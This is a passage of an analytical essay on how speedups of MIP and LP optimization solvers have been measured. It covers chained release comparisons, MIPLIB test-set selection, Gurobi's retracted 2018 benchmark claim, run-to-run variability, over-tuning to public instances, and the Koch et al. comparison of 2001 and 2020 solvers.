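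Bixby left CPLEX and co-founded Gurobi. In 2009 tests on Mittelmann's public benchmarks, Gurobi 1.0 was roughly as fast as CPLEX 11.0, so he treated Gurobi's releases as a continuation of the CPLEX series. The 2015 slides list speedups of 2.4, 2.2, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.2 between successive major releases up to version 6.0, and 1.4 for version 6.5. Their product, allowing for rounding, is 38.6. Multiplying this by the CPLEX speedup of 29,530 gives 1.14 million, which Bixby presents as a machine-independent speedup of over 1.1 million since 1991, or 1.8 times a year.

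The link between the two companies' products rests on a rough equivalence on one four-core machine. The reported Gurobi speedups also vary. In 2012 Bixby gave a total of 16.2 from version 1.0 to 5.0, while the 2015 slides give 12.8 for the same releases. A different test set may explain the gap, which suggests that the second digit in any of these numbers means little.

Koch, Achterberg and colleagues calculated a 55,000-fold speedup from CPLEX 1.2 to 12.2. They also report the progress of XPRESS, a competing solver, on 329 models between 2003 and 2010, but measure it by the fall in total running time. They note that the two measures cannot be compared directly, since a total depends mostly on the slowest models.

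By 2015 Gurobi's library held 3,550 models, and version 6.5 solved 75 percent of them to proven optimality within 30,000 seconds. On another 14 percent it found a feasible solution within 10 percent of the best possible. It found no feasible solution for 107 models, and in half of those cases the obstacle was solving a linear program.

### Picking out the hard models

A time limit hides less of the speedup in direct comparisons over shorter periods, because the old release still finishes many of the models. In a 2004 comparison summarized by Koch and colleagues, Bixby and co-authors ran CPLEX 5.0 (1997) and CPLEX 8.0 (2002) on 758 models and found a geometric mean speedup of about 12. The chained test showed a speedup almost as large for the step from 6.0 to 6.5 alone, although the 2004 comparison covers that step and two more releases. On the models that had taken CPLEX 5.0 more than 27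 hours, the average speedup was 528.

Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling, who both worked on CPLEX, continued the series in 2013. From version 8.0 to version 12.5, released in 2012, they measured a speedup of 4.71 on 2,928 models, or about 17 percent a year. On models that were challenging for version 8.0, the average speedup was 78.6. Version 8.0 hit the 10,000-second time limit on 732 models and version 12.5 on only 87, so these figures are too low.

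The overall averages depend heavily on how many easy models the tester includes. A model that already takes half a second cannot become much faster, so each one included pulls the average towards 1. Koch and colleagues point out that the measured speedup rises with the threshold for discarding models as too easy. In Bixby's test, for example, if the 559 easy models he set aside had shown no speedup and been included in Lodi's average, that average would have fallen from 67.9 to about 24.

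Many users care most about hard models, which is a reason to report them separately, but the results depend on how those models are chosen. Choosing the ones on which the old solver was slow favours the new solver, even if it is no better.

Suppose two equally good solvers each take either 100 or 10,000 seconds on a model, with equal probability and independently of each other. Over all models, the geometric mean speedup is 1. On the models where the old solver took 10,000 seconds, the new solver takes 100 seconds on half, a ratio of 100, and 10,000 seconds on the other half, a ratio of 1, so the geometric mean is 10. This "hard" class shows a tenfold speedup because it consists of the old solver's unlucky runs. Choosing the models where the new solver took 10,000 seconds would show a tenfold slowdown in the same data.

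Counting a model as hard if either solver took long on it removes this bias, because it treats both solvers alike. In the example, the class then contains equal numbers of models with ratios of 100, 1 and 1/100, so their geometric mean is 1, as it should be.

Luck probably accounts for only a small part of the 528-fold speedup. To raise a true speedup of 12 to 528 by luck alone, the lucky and unlucky times would have to differ by a factor of about 1,900 on a typical model. Even the most sensitive model in the row-and-column shuffling experiment varied by only a factor of 915. For Achterberg and Wunderling's 78.6-fold speedup, the corresponding factor is about 280, still larger than expected for a typical model. Hard models did gain more. A cut that removes nine tenths of the tree saves a fraction of a second on a small tree and many hours on a large one.

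A hard class defined by the old solver's times also goes out of date as soon as users have the new solver. It contains problems that people could barely solve in 1997 or 2002, but omits those they had not yet tried to formulate because no solver could have solved them.

### Switching off one component at a time

A speedup between two releases does not show which ideas produced it, so researchers usually switch off one component of the current solver, such as cuts or presolve, and measure how much slower the solver becomes. Bixby and co-authors did this for CPLEX 8.0, and Achterberg and Wunderling did it for CPLEX 12.5.

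The resulting factors do not multiply to the total speedup. Suppose a model takes 1,000 seconds with neither presolve nor cuts, 100 seconds with presolve alone, 50 with cuts alone and 1 second with both. Switching off presolve makes the full solver 50 times slower, and switching off cuts makes it 100 times slower. The product of these factors is 5,000, but the two components together gained only a factor of 1,000. Each component makes the other more effective, and the product counts that extra gain twice. If the full solver took 20 seconds instead of 1, the factors would be 2.5 and 5, with a product of 12.5, although the components together gained a factor of 50. The product is too small in this case because the components overlap, so when one is removed, the other still provides part of the same speedup.

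Koch and colleagues describe both patterns in real solvers. When one presolve step removes some variables, another can often remove more. But when a tester switches a component off, the others often make up part of the loss. Bixby's three-variable example, which branch-and-bound alone can never finish, is an extreme case. Besides rounding the constraint, presolve can delete z, which is fixed at 0. The solver can then detect that the objective is always a whole number and round its bound of 1/2 down to 0. Either step alone solves the problem, so switching off one at a time would show no benefit from either, even though switching off both would leave branch-and-bound unable to finish.

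These tests therefore measure how much today's solver depends on a component, which may differ considerably from what the component contributed when it was introduced. An idea that brought a large gain in 1998 can look minor later because newer techniques provide much of the same benefit. Removing a component also looks less harmful than it is if the tester selects hard models by how slow the full solver was on them, because that selection includes the full solver's unlucky runs.

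### Where 450 billion comes from

Papers that recommend MIP solvers to statisticians and machine-learning researchers often quote a far larger speedup. Dimitris Bertsimas, Angela King and Rahul Mazumder opened a 2016 paper on choosing variables for regression by stating that software and hardware together had made solving MIPs 450 billion times faster between 1991 and 2015. The figure is the product of a 780,000-fold speedup from software and a 570,000-fold speedup from hardware.

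The software factor is Bixby's chained speedup, which multiplies 29,000 for CPLEX by about 27 for Gurobi up to version 6.0. All the reservations about chaining apply to it, but it is at least a figure for MIP solvers.

The hardware factor almost certainly describes the world's fastest supercomputers. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed at solving dense systems of linear equations. The leader on the first list, in June 1993, performed 59.7 billion operations a second. China's Tianhe-2, which led from 2013 to 2015, performed 33.86 million billion, about 567,000 times as many.

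That ratio has little to do with anyone's experience of solving MIPs. Tianhe-2 got its speed from about three million processor cores working at once, while the tests behind the software factor ran on ordinary computers with at most a handful of cores. Supercomputers are also ranked by their speed on dense systems of equations, which is a poor guide to their speed on the systems in a MIP solver, where most coefficients are zero. Supercomputers sped up more than desktop computers partly because governments spent more on them, so some of the factor of 570,000 comes from larger budgets.

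The solver developers' statements imply much smaller hardware factors. Bixby estimated that new software on a 1991 machine would be 400 times faster than 1991 software on a new machine. If the software gain was 1.1 million, that implies a hardware gain of about 2,750. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues put the total speedup from software and hardware at about 100 million over twenty years. Dividing by their software factor of 55,000 leaves about 1,800 for the machines.

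Using 2,750 instead of 570,000 reduces the 450 billion to about 2 billion. Also replacing the chained CPLEX factor of 29,000 with Lodi's 67.9, while keeping 27 for Gurobi, reduces the total to about 5 million. The 5 million figure is too low because the direct comparison counts every model that neither release solved as no progress, but it is based on measured times.

In a 2019 talk, Mittelmann put the historic MIP speedup at one trillion. Even if software up to 2015 accounts for the full factor of 1.1 million, hardware and four more years of releases must account for another factor of about 900,000, which again matches the growth rate of supercomputers.

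## 1992–2024: Choosing the test problems

Bixby measured his MIP speedups on a library that outsiders could not inspect. MIPLIB, the Mixed Integer Programming Library, is public, and both academics and vendors quote results on it. But contributors submit its instances and others choose which to include, and both steps affect every speedup measured on the library.

### How a model gets into a library

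Planners share models that take all night to solve because they have no reason to send anyone a model that solves in two seconds. As Koch and colleagues point out, test collections therefore lean towards instances that are difficult for the solvers of the day. Later solvers have a lot of room to improve on such models, so the measured speedup is larger than what an ordinary user gains.

Modelling habits have the opposite effect, because people write models that current solvers can handle. Suppose a factory wants to schedule a whole year at once, but no solver can do it, so its planners schedule one week at a time. They may submit a week that happens to be slow to solve, but they can't submit the year because nobody has written that model. If a later solver can handle the year, a test set from the earlier period won't capture its enormous gain over older solvers.

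There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel. Testers can limit the first by adding ordinary models to the set, but the second concerns models that do not exist yet, so nobody can say how large it is. Both biases change as solvers improve, and so does the mix of problems that people collect, attempt and count (problem-mix drift).

Submissions may also bias comparisons against particular vendors. A model submitted because CPLEX was slow on it is more likely than average to be one of CPLEX's unlucky cases.

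### Why each edition wore out

Bixby and two colleagues, Boyd and Indovina, compiled the first MIPLIB at the start of the 1990s and a second version in 1992. Later editions carry the dates 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017. Each time, the compilers dropped instances that had become too easy and added harder ones. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch counted how fast two of the editions aged. They call an instance easy if a commercial solver on a high-end PC finishes it within an hour, and hard if somebody has solved it but it does not meet that standard:

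| Edition and date of count | Easy | Hard | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPLIB 2003, at the start | 22 | 3 | 35 |
| MIPLIB 2003, in 2007 | 31 | 22 | 7 |
| MIPLIB 2003, in 2012 | 44 | 12 | 4 |
| MIPLIB 2010, May 2011 | 185 | 42 | 134 |
| MIPLIB 2010, August 2012 | 208 | 50 | 103 |

Faster computers account for some of this, as do special methods developed for famous unsolved instances. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch add that developers tune their solvers on the library's instances, so the table probably overstates progress. A few models remain unsolved. One of them, dano3mip, was already in the 1998 test set and still had no proven optimum in 2022.

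The 2010 edition was the first on which all the major solver developers agreed. Its 361 instances included a benchmark set of 87 for comparing solvers. An instance qualified if at least two solvers could finish it within two hours and it was not too easy, so solvers were bound to solve the whole set before long. By November 2011, according to Mittelmann, Gurobi solved all 87 on 12 threads and 78 on a single thread. By September 2017, both Gurobi and CPLEX solved all 87 on a single thread, so the number of solved instances could no longer show improvement in the two leading solvers.

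The three leading commercial solvers had nearly equal average running times on the 2010 benchmark set, but their times on single instances differed by factors of more than 1,000. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch concluded that such an average is no guide to performance on any particular class of problems, and that a careful or sloppy choice of instances can easily make one solver look 1,000 times faster than another.

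### From 5,721 submissions to 240 instances

For the 2017 edition, a committee of academics and solver developers used a computer procedure to make much of the selection. According to MIPLIB's timeline, submissions closed in April 2017, performance tests began that August and the library came out on 5 November 2018. *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues, 2021) reports that 5,666 of the 5,721 submitted instances remained after a cleanup. The committee then thinned out large groups of closely related models, which left 2,182. The procedure chose a collection of 1,065 from these. Of that collection, 499 were suitable for benchmarking, and 240 of those became the benchmark set.

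The procedure chose instances by solving a sequence of MIPs. Each candidate instance has a binary variable that is 1 if the instance enters the set. Constraints can limit how many instances come from one submitter or one cluster of similar models, and the objective is the total weight of the chosen instances. A 2019 draft of the paper lists the inputs, including a table of numerical features for each instance, clusters of instances with similar features, and clusters of instances on which the solvers had similar relative speeds. The speed clusters let the compilers avoid filling the set with models that suit one vendor.

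This makes it much harder for anyone to pick favourites, but people still decided which features matter and how much weight each instance gets. The procedure could choose only among submitted models, so it balanced the pool without removing its biases.

A new edition also makes it hard to compare results over time. In September 2017, Gurobi 7.5 on 12 threads solved all 87 instances of the old set, with a shifted geometric mean of 27.9 seconds. In November 2018, Gurobi 8.1 on 12 threads solved 212 of the 240 new ones, or 88 percent, with a mean of 207 seconds. The second mean is about seven times as long because the new problems were harder, although the newer version of Gurobi was presumably faster.

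### Ninety-nine instances

Mittelmann had included Gurobi in his public tables since 2010, and for years the company had turned them into bar charts for its advertising. MIPLIB 2017 was introduced in early November 2018 at the annual meeting of INFORMS, the operations research society. At the meeting, Gurobi announced in a workshop, in marketing material and on Twitter that it was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than XPRESS. Its messages suggested that the comparison covered the official benchmark set and that Mittelmann had carried it out.

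Mittelmann had in fact run all three solvers on the full set, with a limit of two hours on 12 threads and one hour on 48. Gurobi took his log files, selected 99 of the 240 instances and calculated its own averages. The results differ widely:

| Gurobi's speed advantage over | CPLEX | XPRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's claim, 99 instances | 2.69 | 5.51 |
| Mittelmann, 240 instances, 12 threads | 1.48 | 2.01 |
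| Mittelmann, 240 instances, 48 threads | 1.35 | 1.90 |

FICO, which owns XPRESS, published its objections in *MIP Benchmarking* without naming Gurobi. It complained that the competitor made general claims from a subset of instances without identifying them or showing the result for the full set. It also objected to the measure, PAR10, because a score with a tenfold penalty for unfinished runs cannot be read as "x times faster".

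In the 12-thread results, CPLEX left 45 of the 240 instances unfinished, XPRESS 60 and Gurobi 28. Counting these runs tenfold raises Gurobi's advantage on the full set only to a factor of about 1.7 over CPLEX and 2.7 over XPRESS, so the penalty alone does not produce the claimed figures.

Leaving out instances on which the solvers tie has a larger effect. If all three had been equally fast on the 141 omitted instances, Gurobi's entire lead would come from the other 99. Its advantage on those would be a factor of roughly 2.6 over CPLEX (1.48 to the power 240/99) and 5.4 over XPRESS, very close to the claim even with no penalty. Readers can't tell from the published totals how much each effect contributed, but neither would have required altering any running times.

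Gurobi retracted the figures in full on 7 November, saying it had thought its selection fair and now realized it was not. It apologized to the MIPLIB committee, on which it had a representative, to IBM and FICO, and to Mittelmann for presenting its own analysis as his. Company representatives also apologized in person at Mittelmann's session on the last day of the meeting.

In December three Gurobi developers, Tobias Achterberg, Zonghao Gu and Michael Winkler, wrote about the affair in *Good Benchmarking Practices – And What Happens If They Are Ignored*. The paper sets out guidelines for choosing test sets and running comparisons, then warns against a comparison that, they write, looks reasonable at first glance but contradicts many of the guidelines and leads to "completely wrong conclusions". Achterberg had also served on the MIPLIB 2017 committee, so the company had expertise, but the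 error is easy to make under pressure from a marketing department.

IBM and FICO told Mittelmann to remove their solvers from all his benchmarks. FICO explained publicly in late December that public benchmarks were of limited value to its customers. Mittelmann then removed Gurobi's results too. Before the meeting, CPLEX had appeared in 15 of his 22 benchmarks, and FICO's solver and Gurobi in 13 each. Afterwards, none of the three appeared in any.

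### How much of a result is luck

Even an honest tester who uses the full set has to deal with performance variability, the large differences in running time between equivalent versions of one model. Ties between branching candidates are one cause. Rounding errors are another, because they differ between processors and compilers and can change the result of a close comparison. The LP code may also stop at a different corner when several are equally good, which leads to different cuts. In an example from 2008, CPLEX solved a model called 10teams in 0.41 seconds without branching on a Linux machine, but needed 41 seconds and 1,426 nodes under IBM's AIX operating system.

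In the largest measurement so far, *When Solvers Get Moody* (2026), Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues ran the academic solver SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 MIPLIB instances, shuffling rows and columns and changing the random seed, which the solver uses to make arbitrary choices. Most instances were fairly stable, but a minority varied enormously, including some small and fast ones. On one instance, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 reached the four-hour limit. The number of nodes ranged from 2,837 to 3.8 million.

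Another instance was officially unsolved, but SCIP proved its optimum in two of the 100 runs, once after 123 seconds and once after almost three hours. The number of unsolved instances in a library thus depends partly on how many times people have tried to solve them.

Variability also seems to depend partly on the model itself. MIPLIB 2010 included variability scores for 38 of the instances, based on the solvers of its day, and the new ranking has a correlation of 0.68 with the old one. Adegbindin and colleagues could also predict a good part of the variability from facts available early in a run, such as how degenerate the first LP is.

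Luck affects a large average much less than a single running time. Berthold (2019), who develops XPRESS at FICO, ran the solver on ten random permutations of all 240 benchmark instances. The running time varied by more than a factor of 2 on 118 instances and by more than a factor of 10 on 30. In the worst case, one permutation took 0.02 seconds and another hit the time limit. But the average over the whole set differed by only 4 percent between the best and worst permutation. Since this variation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of instances, a set of 25 similar instances would show a spread of about 12 percent.

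A difference of 4 percent is small compared with the usual gain from a new release, but that gain varies from instance to instance. In one comparison Berthold shows, a new version was about 30 percent faster on average over the 87 instances of the 2010 set. It solved about half of them faster, one by a factor of 45, and about 40 percent more slowly, by up to a factor of 4. A customer with a single model could easily think the new version was worse.

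The main remedy is to run every instance many times, with some variation between runs. Berthold reports that changing the random seed does not affect the average speed but produces little variation. Fully random permutations produce a lot, but they also slow the solver overall, because they destroy useful order in the model and make worse use of the processor's fast memory. FICO therefore also uses cyclic shifts, which move rows from the end of the list to the front and keep most neighbours together. The company also changes its test seeds after each release so that its developers do not tune the solver to one set of lucky runs.

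Statistical tests help to decide whether a remaining difference is real. In Mittelmann's 12-thread table, Gurobi solved 17 more instances than CPLEX. McNemar's test, which Berthold recommends for such counts, uses only the instances that exactly one of the two solved. If Gurobi alone solved b instances and CPLEX alone solved c, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The totals do not determine b and c, but they limit them. If every instance was solved by at least one of the two, b is 45, c is 28 and the statistic is 3.96, just above the threshold. The statistic rises with the number of instances that neither solved, so Gurobi's lead is significant in every case. With 25 such instances, for example, b is 20, c is 3 and the statistic is 12.6.

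Koch and colleagues tested whether solvers have become steadier over twenty years. They made ten random permutations of each instance that both the old and new solvers could solve, and limited each run to two hours. For each permutation they recorded the fewest nodes that any solver of that generation needed, added 100, and divided the standard deviation of the results by their mean. This score averaged 0.138 for the old solvers, 0.070 for the new ones on one thread and 0.114 for the new ones on eight threads.

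Variability on a single thread has thus roughly halved, but some of the drop may come from how it is measured. The instances are ones that solvers from around 2001 could handle, and new solvers often finish these in a few nodes. If a new solver needs 10 nodes on one permutation and 50 on another, the added 100 turns these into 110 and 150, and the score is 0.15. An old solver that needs 10,000 and 50,000 nodes has the same relative spread but a score of 0.66. The constant is useful because the difference between one node and two doesn't matter in practice, but it also means that smaller trees can lower the score even if the search is no steadier.

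### Tuning to the test

Vendors know the 240 instances and can run them as often as they like. Choosing the best result from several tries looks like progress even if the solver hasn't improved. In 2013 Mittelmann ran CPLEX and Gurobi on 25 awkward instances, first with the default settings and then with five random seeds, keeping the best time for each instance. The best of five runs was 1.4 times faster than the default for CPLEX and 2.2 times faster for Gurobi.

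Sun, Li and Yin (2024) took this much further in *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis*. They work at Alibaba, which develops a competing solver, MindOpt. They left the 2019 release of CPLEX unchanged but adjusted up to 47 of its settings separately for each instance. With its default settings, CPLEX solved 214 of the 240 benchmark instances, with a shifted geometric mean time of 163 seconds. With the adjusted settings, it solved 232, with a mean of 59.6 seconds. On one packing model, CPLEX hit the two-hour limit with the default settings and finished in under 3 seconds with the adjusted ones.

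The speedup of 2.7 equals more than six years of new releases at the 17 percent a year that Achterberg and Wunderling measured for CPLEX up to 2012. It also put a five-year-old solver ahead of every current one in Mittelmann's table, where Gurobi led with 229 solved instances and a mean of 72 seconds on a similar machine. Some of the gain is real, since default settings are not perfect for any single model and customers tune solvers too. But these settings were for known instances, and a user with a new model would have to find good ones from scratch. Sun and colleagues describe tuning for MIPLIB 2017 as common among commercial teams and think the CPLEX team did less of it than others.

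Mittelmann suspected that several solvers in his tables were over-tuned, possibly with the help of machine learning. Mittelmann (2024), in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, describes two countermeasures. He stopped disclosing a quarter of his LP instances. For MIPs, he used SCIP to shuffle the rows and columns of each instance and apply a light presolve, which gives a mathematically equivalent problem that a solver is less likely to recognize. He then ran the solvers on both versions of the 240 instances:

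| Solver | Solved, original | Solved, modified | Speed relative to SCIP, original | Speed relative to SCIP, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | 220 | 217 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| OptVerse | 222 | 203 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Taylor | 227 | 181 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| LEOPT | 179 | 150 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| HiGHS | 159 | 151 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SCIP | 139 | 128 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling hurts every solver a little, so the fairest baseline is the drop for the open-source solvers SCIP and HiGHS, which solved 11 and 8 fewer instances. COPT, a newer commercial solver, solved only three fewer. Taylor had solved the most original instances but solved 46 fewer after the change, and its speed advantage over SCIP halved, as did OptVerse's. These results are consistent with over-tuning but don't prove it, because a solver may legitimately exploit the order in which a modeller writes constraints, and SCIP's presolve could have interfered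 with some solvers' own presolve. Still, the solvers' ranking on the public instances was a poor guide to their ranking on the altered versions.

### The leaders leave

After 2018, newer solvers took the empty places in Mittelmann's tables. By the end of 2023 Gurobi had returned and ranked first on MIPLIB, but it withdrew from all the benchmarks in August 2024. MindOpt left the MIP tables the following month and, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, withdrew from the remaining benchmarks on 24 December 2024.

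Gurobi's reasons were that many of the test sets were too small by current standards, and that the administrators lacked the time and resources to check solutions and detect over-tuning, especially by machine learning. In *How to Benchmark Optimization Solutions the Right Way*, Gurobi adds that many public test sets are outdated in size and complexity, and advises customers to test solvers on their own models.

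The evidence on tuning supports much of this. Mittelmann's resources really were limited. He had a small US government grant for benchmarking from 2000 to 2003 and has worked without support since. In 2003 the commercial developers discussed a fund to pay for the work, but the makers of CPLEX were not in favour. But a vendor that withdraws from the benchmarks can still test privately, while its customers lose an independent check on its advertising. In 2019, after the first withdrawals, Mittelmann concluded, "Now users have to benchmark themselves again".

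The remaining tables can mislead anyone who uses them to follow progress, because Gurobi's departure changed which solver is fastest. In December 2023 SCIP took 12.3 times as long as Gurobi, then the fastest solver on the benchmark set, and 7 times as long as COPT. In November 2025 COPT was the fastest, and SCIP took 8.4 times as long, according to Matt Miltenberger's *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*. Gurobi's departure therefore makes academic software appear to have caught up by a third, although SCIP's gap to COPT grew a little. Even the comparison with COPT is rough, because the 2025 table uses modified instances.

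Outsiders can therefore no longer tell how CPLEX, Gurobi and XPRESS compare, how far ahead of the free solvers they are, or how quickly the best available solver improves from year to year. The vendors do not supply this information either. Gurobi's *Put Our Solver to the Test* says that competitors' licences forbid Gurobi to publish comparisons on its own, larger library of test problems. IBM and FICO complained in 2019 that Gurobi had long held licences for their solvers while refusing to license its own solver to them, and Gurobi made similar accusations.

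Academics can still run some commercial solvers. Adegbindin and colleagues ran Gurobi on 388 instances, though they were studying variability and did not compare speeds. The public test set still dates from 2017. In 2024 Mittelmann hoped that a committee for a new MIPLIB would deal with over-tuning. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) introduces a benchmark of how quickly solvers find good solutions, but its 233 instances still come from the 2017 set.

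Comparisons across many years depend even more on the vendors' goodwill, because outsiders need solver versions that are no longer sold. Koch and colleagues could compare solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 only because IBM, FICO and MOSEK supplied the old versions.

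## 2020–2022: Twenty-year-old solvers against new ones

Most earlier estimates of long-run speedup followed one company's solver from release to release. Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers on sale around 2001 with the best of 2020, running both on the same eight-core desktop computer. Better software made solving LPs about 9 times faster and MIPs about 50 times faster, and hardware added a factor of about 20. The factor of 50 excludes most of the instances in the newest MIP test set, because the old solvers could not solve them within a day.

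### Two virtual best solvers

For each period, the study used a virtual best solver, a hypothetical solver whose time on each instance is that of the fastest real solver. For MIPs, the old one combined CPLEX 7.0 from 2000 and XPRESS 14.10 from 2002, and the new one combined CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and XPRESS 8.11, all from 2019 or 2020. For LPs, both also included a version of MOSEK, and the new one included COPT. The old MIP solvers ran on one thread, and each new solver ran once on one thread and once on up to eight.

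A virtual best solver measures the progress of the whole field, since someone with a difficult instance can try every solver on the market. The choice of solver matters a great deal for MIPs. According to lecture slides by Koch and colleagues, the virtual best solver in the MIPLIB 2017 tests solved more instances in two seconds than the virtual worst solved in four hours. But a customer with a licence for only one solver did not get the virtual best solver's speed in 2001 or in 2020.

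The method also slightly favours the new solvers. MIP running times depend partly on chance, and the new virtual solver takes the best of six runs on each MIP, while the old one takes the best of two. In Mittelmann's experiment with random seeds, the best of five runs was 1.4 to 2.2 times faster than a default run, so the extra runs might explain a factor of about that size, but not a factor of 50.

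Koch and colleagues also question the comparison's fairness because vendors had tuned their newer solvers on MIPLIB instances, which probably exaggerates progress. They add that all solvers ran with default settings, and the old defaults may have been worse. An expert might have improved the old programs' results by tuning them by hand, but the new programs have more settings to adjust.

### A factor of 20 from the machine

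To measure hardware alone, the team found a working 870 MHz Pentium III. They first solved 33 LPs with the barrier method of CPLEX 7.0, on one thread and without crossover. The modern computer was 21 times faster on average, with individual speedups from 16 to nearly 47. The second test used CPLEX's unchanged network code on 16 problems, and the mean time fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, a speedup of 20.6.

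The agreement is reassuring because the two codes depend on different parts of a computer. Barrier methods mostly do arithmetic on large matrices, while the network code depends heavily on memory speed. Clock speed explains only a factor of about 5, since the modern processor runs at up to 4.7 GHz. The rest comes from faster memory and from processors that do more work per clock cycle.

Multiplying the two factors gives a total speedup of about 1,000 for MIPs and 180 for LPs. Because both generations of software ran on the modern machine, the software factor again includes the whole interaction between hardware and software, including the benefit of extra processor cores, which the new MIP solvers can use but the old ones can't. The hardware factor comes from LPs and network problems, and nobody checked whether old MIP codes gain as much. The hardware factor was only 9.5 on a fully loaded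 machine.

Nine MIP instances provide a rough check on the figure of 1,000, because the team timed the old solvers on the Pentium and the new ones on the modern machine. The geometric mean of the nine total speedups is about 565, which is at least in the same region, though the instances are only illustrations. The largest speedup was on neos-1171737, which took the old solvers 32 hours and 28,354 nodes and the new ones 2.67 seconds and one node. On nw04, where the old solvers needed only 131 nodes, the total speedup was 33, not much more than the faster machine alone would give.

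### What the averages cover

The LP test set had 60 instances, most of them from Mittelmann's LP benchmarks and the LP relaxations of MIPLIB 2017 instances. The team added three large energy models from its own research to include some hard instances that were not in any benchmark.

The MIPs came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. Twelve instances were excluded because no new solver could finish them within six hours, so the old solvers presumably had little chance. Three more were excluded for numerical trouble. Another 19 were excluded because the old solvers finished them in under ten seconds and the new ones in under one second, which made the timings too coarse for a meaningful ratio. This left 339 instances.

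Leaving out very easy instances and unsolved ones, which Lodi seems to have counted, raises the average speedup. The rule on easy instances was stricter for LPs, excluding any that either the old or the new solver solved quickly. This also removed any LP whose solve time had fallen from several minutes to half a second, which lowers the average.

The speedups cover only instances that both virtual solvers finished within 24 hours, which were 56 of the 60 LPs but only 105 of the 339 MIPs, or 31 percent. The factors of 9 and 50 are shifted geometric means over these instances, with a shift of one second. The team also counted every time below one second as one second. This understates the speedup on some MIPs that took the old solvers up to 6,000 seconds and the new ones less than one.

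The old virtual solver never beat the new one, though the two tied on nw04. The MIP speedups varied far more than the LP ones. The new solvers took less than three minutes on every instance that the old solvers could finish in a day.

Over about twenty years, the software speedup of 50 for MIPs is equivalent to 22 percent a year, the software speedup of 9 for LPs to about 12 percent, and the hardware speedup of 20 to 16 percent. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 57 percent of the total gain for MIPs and 42 percent for LPs. The MIP software rate lies between the 17 percent a year that Achterberg and Wunderling measured for CPLEX from 2002 to 2012 and the 30 percent in Lodi's comparison of 1991 with 2007. It is far below the 90 percent a year of Bixby's chained speedup. The test sets and the treatment of unfinished runs differ, but direct comparisons gave annual rates of the same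 order.

For LPs, Koch and colleagues note that the fastest choice in 2020 beat the fastest choice in 2001, although a given algorithm in a given solver often ran no faster than before. The gain thus depends on picking the right method for each model, as in Bixby's best-of-three comparison. Given enough time and memory, the old codes could solve every LP in the test set that the new ones could.

The exceptions are LPs of extreme size. No code could solve zib03, with 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, when it became public in January 2008. Barrier methods needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few computers had. Christian Bliek solved it in April 2009 with CPLEX by keeping part of the data on disk, which took 139 days at 56 hours per step. A modern code on an 88-core machine takes 16.5 hours. That is a speedup of about 200 from software and hardware together, far more than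 the average for ordinary LPs.

### The 149 instances without a speedup

The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2017, or 62 percent, even with a whole day on the modern computer. Given the hardware factor, that day corresponds to nearly three weeks on a Pentium III. The new virtual solver finished the same 149 instances in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. It took less than ten minutes on 123 of them and more than an hour on only two. (One passage of the paper, and one of the slides, give 156 instances instead of 149, next to the same 62 percent. But 156 of 240 would be 65 percent, and the rest of the paper gives 149.)

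All three new solvers finished 105 of the 149 instances within six hours, and only 12 were solved by just one of them, so the result did not depend on one exceptional program.

The factor of 50 therefore leaves out the largest gain. It averages over instances that were already solvable in 2001, and earlier studies had found that hard instances gain most. Selecting instances that the old solvers could solve also favours their lucky runs, which lowers the measured speedup a little more. According to Koch and colleagues, an unsolvable instance typically first becomes solvable, almost always because of a better algorithm. Software and hardware then both cut its running time until it counts as easy, and after that only hardware helps much. A ratio of running times can't include the first step, because there is no old time to divide by.

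Search trees have also shrunk. Among the 339 MIPs, the old solvers finished two without branching and the new ones finished 25. Some instances have a small tree but are still slow because their first LP is hard, and extra cores help little when nearly all the time goes into the first node. Of the 13 MIPLIB 2017 instances on which the new solvers needed more than half an hour, a single-threaded run was the fastest on four.

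### How the scoring rule sets the answer

To show what would happen if they put all of MIPLIB 2017 into one score, Koch and colleagues calculated it with several values for unfinished runs. All the scores use the same solvers and the same machine:

| An unfinished run counts as | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| ten times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| a hundred times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

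The largest factor is 220 times the smallest. Each step down the table multiplies the score by about 6.1 with the one-hour limit and about 4.9 with the 24-hour limit, without anyone running a solver again. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose the old solver leaves a share f of the instances unfinished and the new one finishes practically everything. Raising the penalty tenfold makes the ratio ten times larger on those instances and leaves the others alone, so the geometric mean grows by a factor of

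10^f.

A growth of 4.9 implies that f is about 0.69. This is more than 149 in 240 (0.62), presumably in part because the calculation does not count some excluded instances. Counting each unfinished run as a thousand times the limit would raise the 24-hour score to about 40,000.

The time limit works in nearly the same way. A run that fails under both limits counts for 24 times as much under the longer one. If this happens on 69 percent of the instances, the average should rise by a factor of 24^0.69, or about 9. It actually rose from 37 to 335, which is also a factor of about 9. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from recording a larger number for runs that failed both times.

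The score of 335 is roughly a weighted geometric mean of two speedups. On the newly solvable instances, the old time is recorded as a day, the time limit, and the new time averages 104 seconds, a ratio of 830. On the rest, the measured speedup is about 50. Weighting these by 69 and 31 percent gives about 350, close to the actual score. Unlike the measured 50, the 830 depends on the time limit, and a limit of a week would raise it to 5,800.

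Koch and colleagues therefore report the two groups separately. They found a speedup of 50 on the instances that both generations solved, and found that 62 percent of the benchmark set had become solvable. Neither number depends on a penalty, and both depend much less on the time limit than the combined score does. Extending the old solvers' limit from two hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more instances.

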